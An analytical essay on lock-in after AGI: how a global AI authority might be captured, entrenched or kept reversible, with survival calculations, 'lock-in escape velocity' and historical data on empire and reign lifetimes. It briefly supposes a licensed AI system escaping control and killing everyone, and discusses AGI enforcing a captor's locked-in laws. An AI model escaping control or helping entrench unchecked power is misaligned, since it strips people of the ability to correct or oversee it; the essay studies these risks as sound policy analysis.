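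The length of time for which nobody can challenge an authority is a poor measure of the harm it might do, because the harm also depends on which decisions are made in that time. MacAskill expects AGI to bring many of the decisions with lasting effects, including who owns resources in space and what rights AIs have, into a period of years or decades. If he is right, ten years without outside checks just after AGI arrives could do more lasting damage than a century of unchecked power over an ordinary industry.

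An authority could also make a fatal error even if outsiders kept every means of restraining it. If it licensed an AI system that escaped control and killed everyone, nobody would be left to appeal the decision, so only a veto beforehand would help against such an error.

### Rules that keep the future open

Policy fixity can protect people as well as trap them. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that if there is some constant chance each year of entering a state the world cannot leave, the world will eventually enter one. For example, if the chance that some group permanently imposes its values is 0.1% a year, the world has about a 37% chance of avoiding this for a thousand years and less than a 1% chance of avoiding it for five thousand. Keeping the future open therefore requires protection against such states.

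This is why MacAskill, in a passage Hanson quotes on Overcoming Bias, describes a "lock-in paradox" in which people have to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a worse lock-in. He expects that if everyone were left to compete, the ideologies with the most military power would suppress the rest. He also sees a short-term benefit, because countries would have less reason to race towards AGI and neglect safety if everyone were sure that nobody could lock in their values.

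*AGI and Lock-in* favours a middle course, an institution that only endorsed sources of change, such as democratic votes, can alter. This is hard to enforce, because an authority strong enough to stop any general from overruling the voters is also strong enough to ignore the vote, unless its AI systems really are loyal to the voters.

This is close to Hanson's objection that a central power strong enough to limit competition could impose lasting values of its own. He suspects that many people favour such limits because they believe they already know the best values and fear that these would lose in open competition. He credits MacAskill with being less sure of current values, but doubts that expert deliberation has changed values much in the past, so he expects less benefit from a long period of it.

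Critics of the long reflection also argue, according to EA Forum's *Long reflection*, that people would have to make large, irreversible decisions about matters such as global governance and settling space before the world was safe enough for centuries of thought. The reflection was supposed to inform those decisions.

The paradox is less severe when the fixed rules limit the authority itself. A charter might say that the authority may never have troops, own more than a tenth of the world's AI chips, or raise money except through annual contributions from its members. Governments could enforce these rules with the armies they had kept, so they would not have to trust the authority to restrain itself. The ban on troops would help to keep the authority weak, whereas a permanent ban on AGI needs a strong enforcer. However, these limits might leave the authority helpless in an emergency that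 its founders had not foreseen.

Some people would rather make nothing permanent. Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years, and that enforcing it for longer is "an act of force and not of right". MacAskill cites the letter in support of reauthorisation clauses. He suggests measuring the period before renewal by an amount of computing instead of a number of years, presumably because AI might bring about decades of change in a few months. But in a footnote in the collected Forethought essays, he warns that people could spend huge resources competing for influence whenever renewal came up.

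An authority that is too easy to undo may also fail at its task. Suppose a ban on a dangerous kind of AI has to hold for thirty years, until researchers know how to make it safe. If opponents have a 5% chance of repealing the ban in any year, it has a 21% chance of lasting. If they have a 0.5% chance, it has an 86% chance of lasting. A government that expected repeal within a few years would also have good reason to stockpile chips. If a single project could kill everyone, lifting the ban too early would be an error that nobody could correct.

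A ban can be durable even if the authority enforcing it can be removed. Governments could make the ban very hard to lift while keeping an easy way to dismiss the inspectors and give their work to another body.

### From survival to capture

Institutional survival gives factions more time to take over the authority, although it seems the mildest of the three kinds of irreversibility. If the chance of capture were 0.5% a year, an invented figure, the cumulative chance would be about 5% over ten years, 22% over fifty and 39% over a century.

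Nobody has measured how often factions capture global authorities, but the lifetimes of empires give a very rough idea of how often large political structures break down. Discover's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution* reports that Samuel Arbesman's study of 41 empires found an average lifetime of 220 years. Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, used more data and found a typical lifetime of about 300 years. If captures were as common as the ends of empires, the chance of one within a century would be 37% on Arbesman's figure and 28% on Ciliberti's. Many empires ended through conquest rather than capture from inside, so the comparison shows only that 0.5% a year isn't an absurd guess.

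How bad a capture would be depends mostly on whether outsiders could reverse it. If they always recovered the authority after an average of five years, a captor would control it only about 2.5% of the time. If they could never recover it, there would be a 39% chance that a captor controlled it at the end of the century. Between these extremes, if one captor in ten became impossible to remove, the chance of this happening within a century would be about 5%. This comparison is the strongest support for the argument from lost correction, because the yearly chance of capture is the same in each case and only outsiders' ability to reverse it differs.

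The yearly chance of capture is unlikely to stay constant. A faction has little to gain from capturing an inspectorate that can only write reports, but capturing a licensing body would let it deny chips to its opponents. That power would be worth more as AI became more important to armies and economies. A body's survival is therefore most dangerous when its powers grow over time.

Fixed rules can make capture less attractive. If no council could give the authority an army or let it license its friends' companies on easier terms, a faction that took over the council would gain very little. But a faction that did take over could use the same kind of rule to protect itself. MacAskill describes how a group might at first only secure its hold on power, and later begin to lock in particular laws. If an AGI enforced those laws, capture would have turned an authority that merely survives into one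 that nobody can challenge, and then into one whose policies are fixed as well.

### Lock-in escape velocity

MacAskill describes leaders who secure ten years in power, use them to secure twenty more, and then use those to secure forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity", after "longevity escape velocity", the point at which people's life expectancy rises faster than they age.

Whether such leaders could rule forever depends on how their chance of losing power changes from one period to the next. Call the chance p₁ in the first ten years, p₂ in the next twenty, p₃ in the next forty, and so on, each assuming they have lasted until then. Their chance of staying in power through every period is (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…. If none of the chances is 100%, this product is above zero only when the sum p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + … is finite.

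The table compares three groups of leaders who each have a 10% chance of losing power in the first ten years.

| How the risk changes | Still in power after 70 years | After 10,230 years | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves with each new period | 83% | 81% | 81% |
| Stays at 10% for each period | 73% | 35% | 0% |
| Stays the same for each year | 48% | Practically 0% | 0% |

The risks the first group will ever face add up to 20%, so it has about an 81% chance of never losing power. More than half of that risk comes in the first ten years, so outsiders who hope to remove such leaders should act early.

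The second group will lose power eventually, but perhaps not for a very long time. It has a 35% chance of keeping power through ten periods, which is 10,230 years, and a 17% chance of keeping it through seventeen, which is more than a million. A proof that no regime can last forever therefore does not rule out a regime that lasts a million years. Even this group must roughly halve its yearly risk of losing power from one period to the next, to keep the risk per period at 10% while the periods double in length.

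In a footnote, MacAskill says that a yearly risk that changes smoothly must fall faster than 1/t, where t is the time in power. This condition is necessary but not quite sufficient to keep the total risk finite, because a risk proportional to 1/(t log t) meets it and still adds up without limit.

Most of the historical evidence looks like the bottom row or worse. *Here today, gone tomorrow?*, by Haywood, Khmaladze and Brownrigg, examines the reigns of Chinese emperors from 221 BC to 1911. The reigns ended at a constant rate, with a half-life of ten years, so an emperor who had ruled for thirty years was no safer than one who had just taken the throne. At that rate, the chance of lasting through successive periods of ten, twenty and forty years is less than 1%. If emperors had been able to use their power to make their rule more secure, the rate should have fallen the longer they ruled.

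But emperors aged, and a person's risk of dying doubles roughly every six or seven years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023). A constant overall rate could therefore combine a falling political risk with a rising medical one.

States don't have bodies, but they did no better. In *The vulnerability of aging states*, Marten Scheffer and colleagues examined 324 premodern states over five millennia and found that the risk of a state ending rose during its first 200 years and then levelled off. The lifetimes of empires also fit a constant risk of ending fairly well. International organisations, however, tend to become less likely to end after their first few decades, but they have rarely had power that anyone needed to overthrow.

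None of these rulers had AGI, which could remove some of the past causes of instability that *AGI and Lock-in* discusses. Foreign armies ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after twelve years, but a world government would have no foreign enemies, and loyal AI systems would not mutiny. Leaders' deaths also cause instability, though people disagree about how much. Bryan Caplan thinks that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg indicates that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer, so ending ageing would not be enough to keep most dictators in power indefinitely.

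*AGI and Lock-in* also gives reasons why the risk might keep falling. A regime doesn't have to pay for all its security at once or have all the technology from the start. Much of the expense, such as setting up a system to vet essential AI, might be a one-off, and further gains in stability could then be cheap. The regime would also learn how to build more stable AI systems.

But some risks may not fall however much a regime spends. Suppose there is always a one-in-100,000 chance each year of a fatal fault in its AI systems. This adds almost nothing to the danger in the first ten years. But the eleventh period lasts 10,240 years, and the risk from this fault alone is nearly 10%. In the fourteenth period, which lasts 81,920 years, it is 56%. Any constant yearly risk, however small, therefore rules out escape velocity in the strict sense. The regime's eventual end would still be little comfort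 to people who lived under it during the first fifty thousand years.

All of these calculations assume that the leaders keep wanting power. In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, MacAskill (2025) describes a benign version of escape velocity in which motives matter more. In one example, the country that leads in AI pauses development for a month. Its leaders realise they need more time, so they extend the pause by another month, and then by several. In another, they invite every country to a convention that has a month to write a constitution for the world after AGI, and the delegates adopt a temporary one for a year while they keep talking.

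Jacob Watts, a reader of the post, pointed out that in the story about leaders who entrench themselves, their motives stay the same and power brings more power, but in the story about pauses the motives change, so it is less clear why each pause should lead to a longer one. Watts also noted that a series of ever longer temporary constitutions would itself fix the world's arrangements for longer and longer periods. Another reader, OscarD, worried that people who want rapid progress would see a one-month pause as a slippery slope, and that advertising possible extensions could make even the first month harder to agree on.

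Entrenched leaders' motives could also change. If there were a 5% chance in each period that they decided to give up power, there would be a 40% chance that they did so within ten periods, and they would almost certainly do so eventually. To rule forever, they would need to keep lowering that chance toward zero. They might do this by altering their own preferences, or by choosing successors who would never consider giving up power. MacAskill's leaders would then have removed the last source of correction, their own ability to change their minds.

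A temporary AI authority could follow either version, depending on who decides whether to extend it. If every government has to agree to each extension, any one of them can end the arrangement by changing its mind, but if the authority extends its own mandate, only its leaders can.
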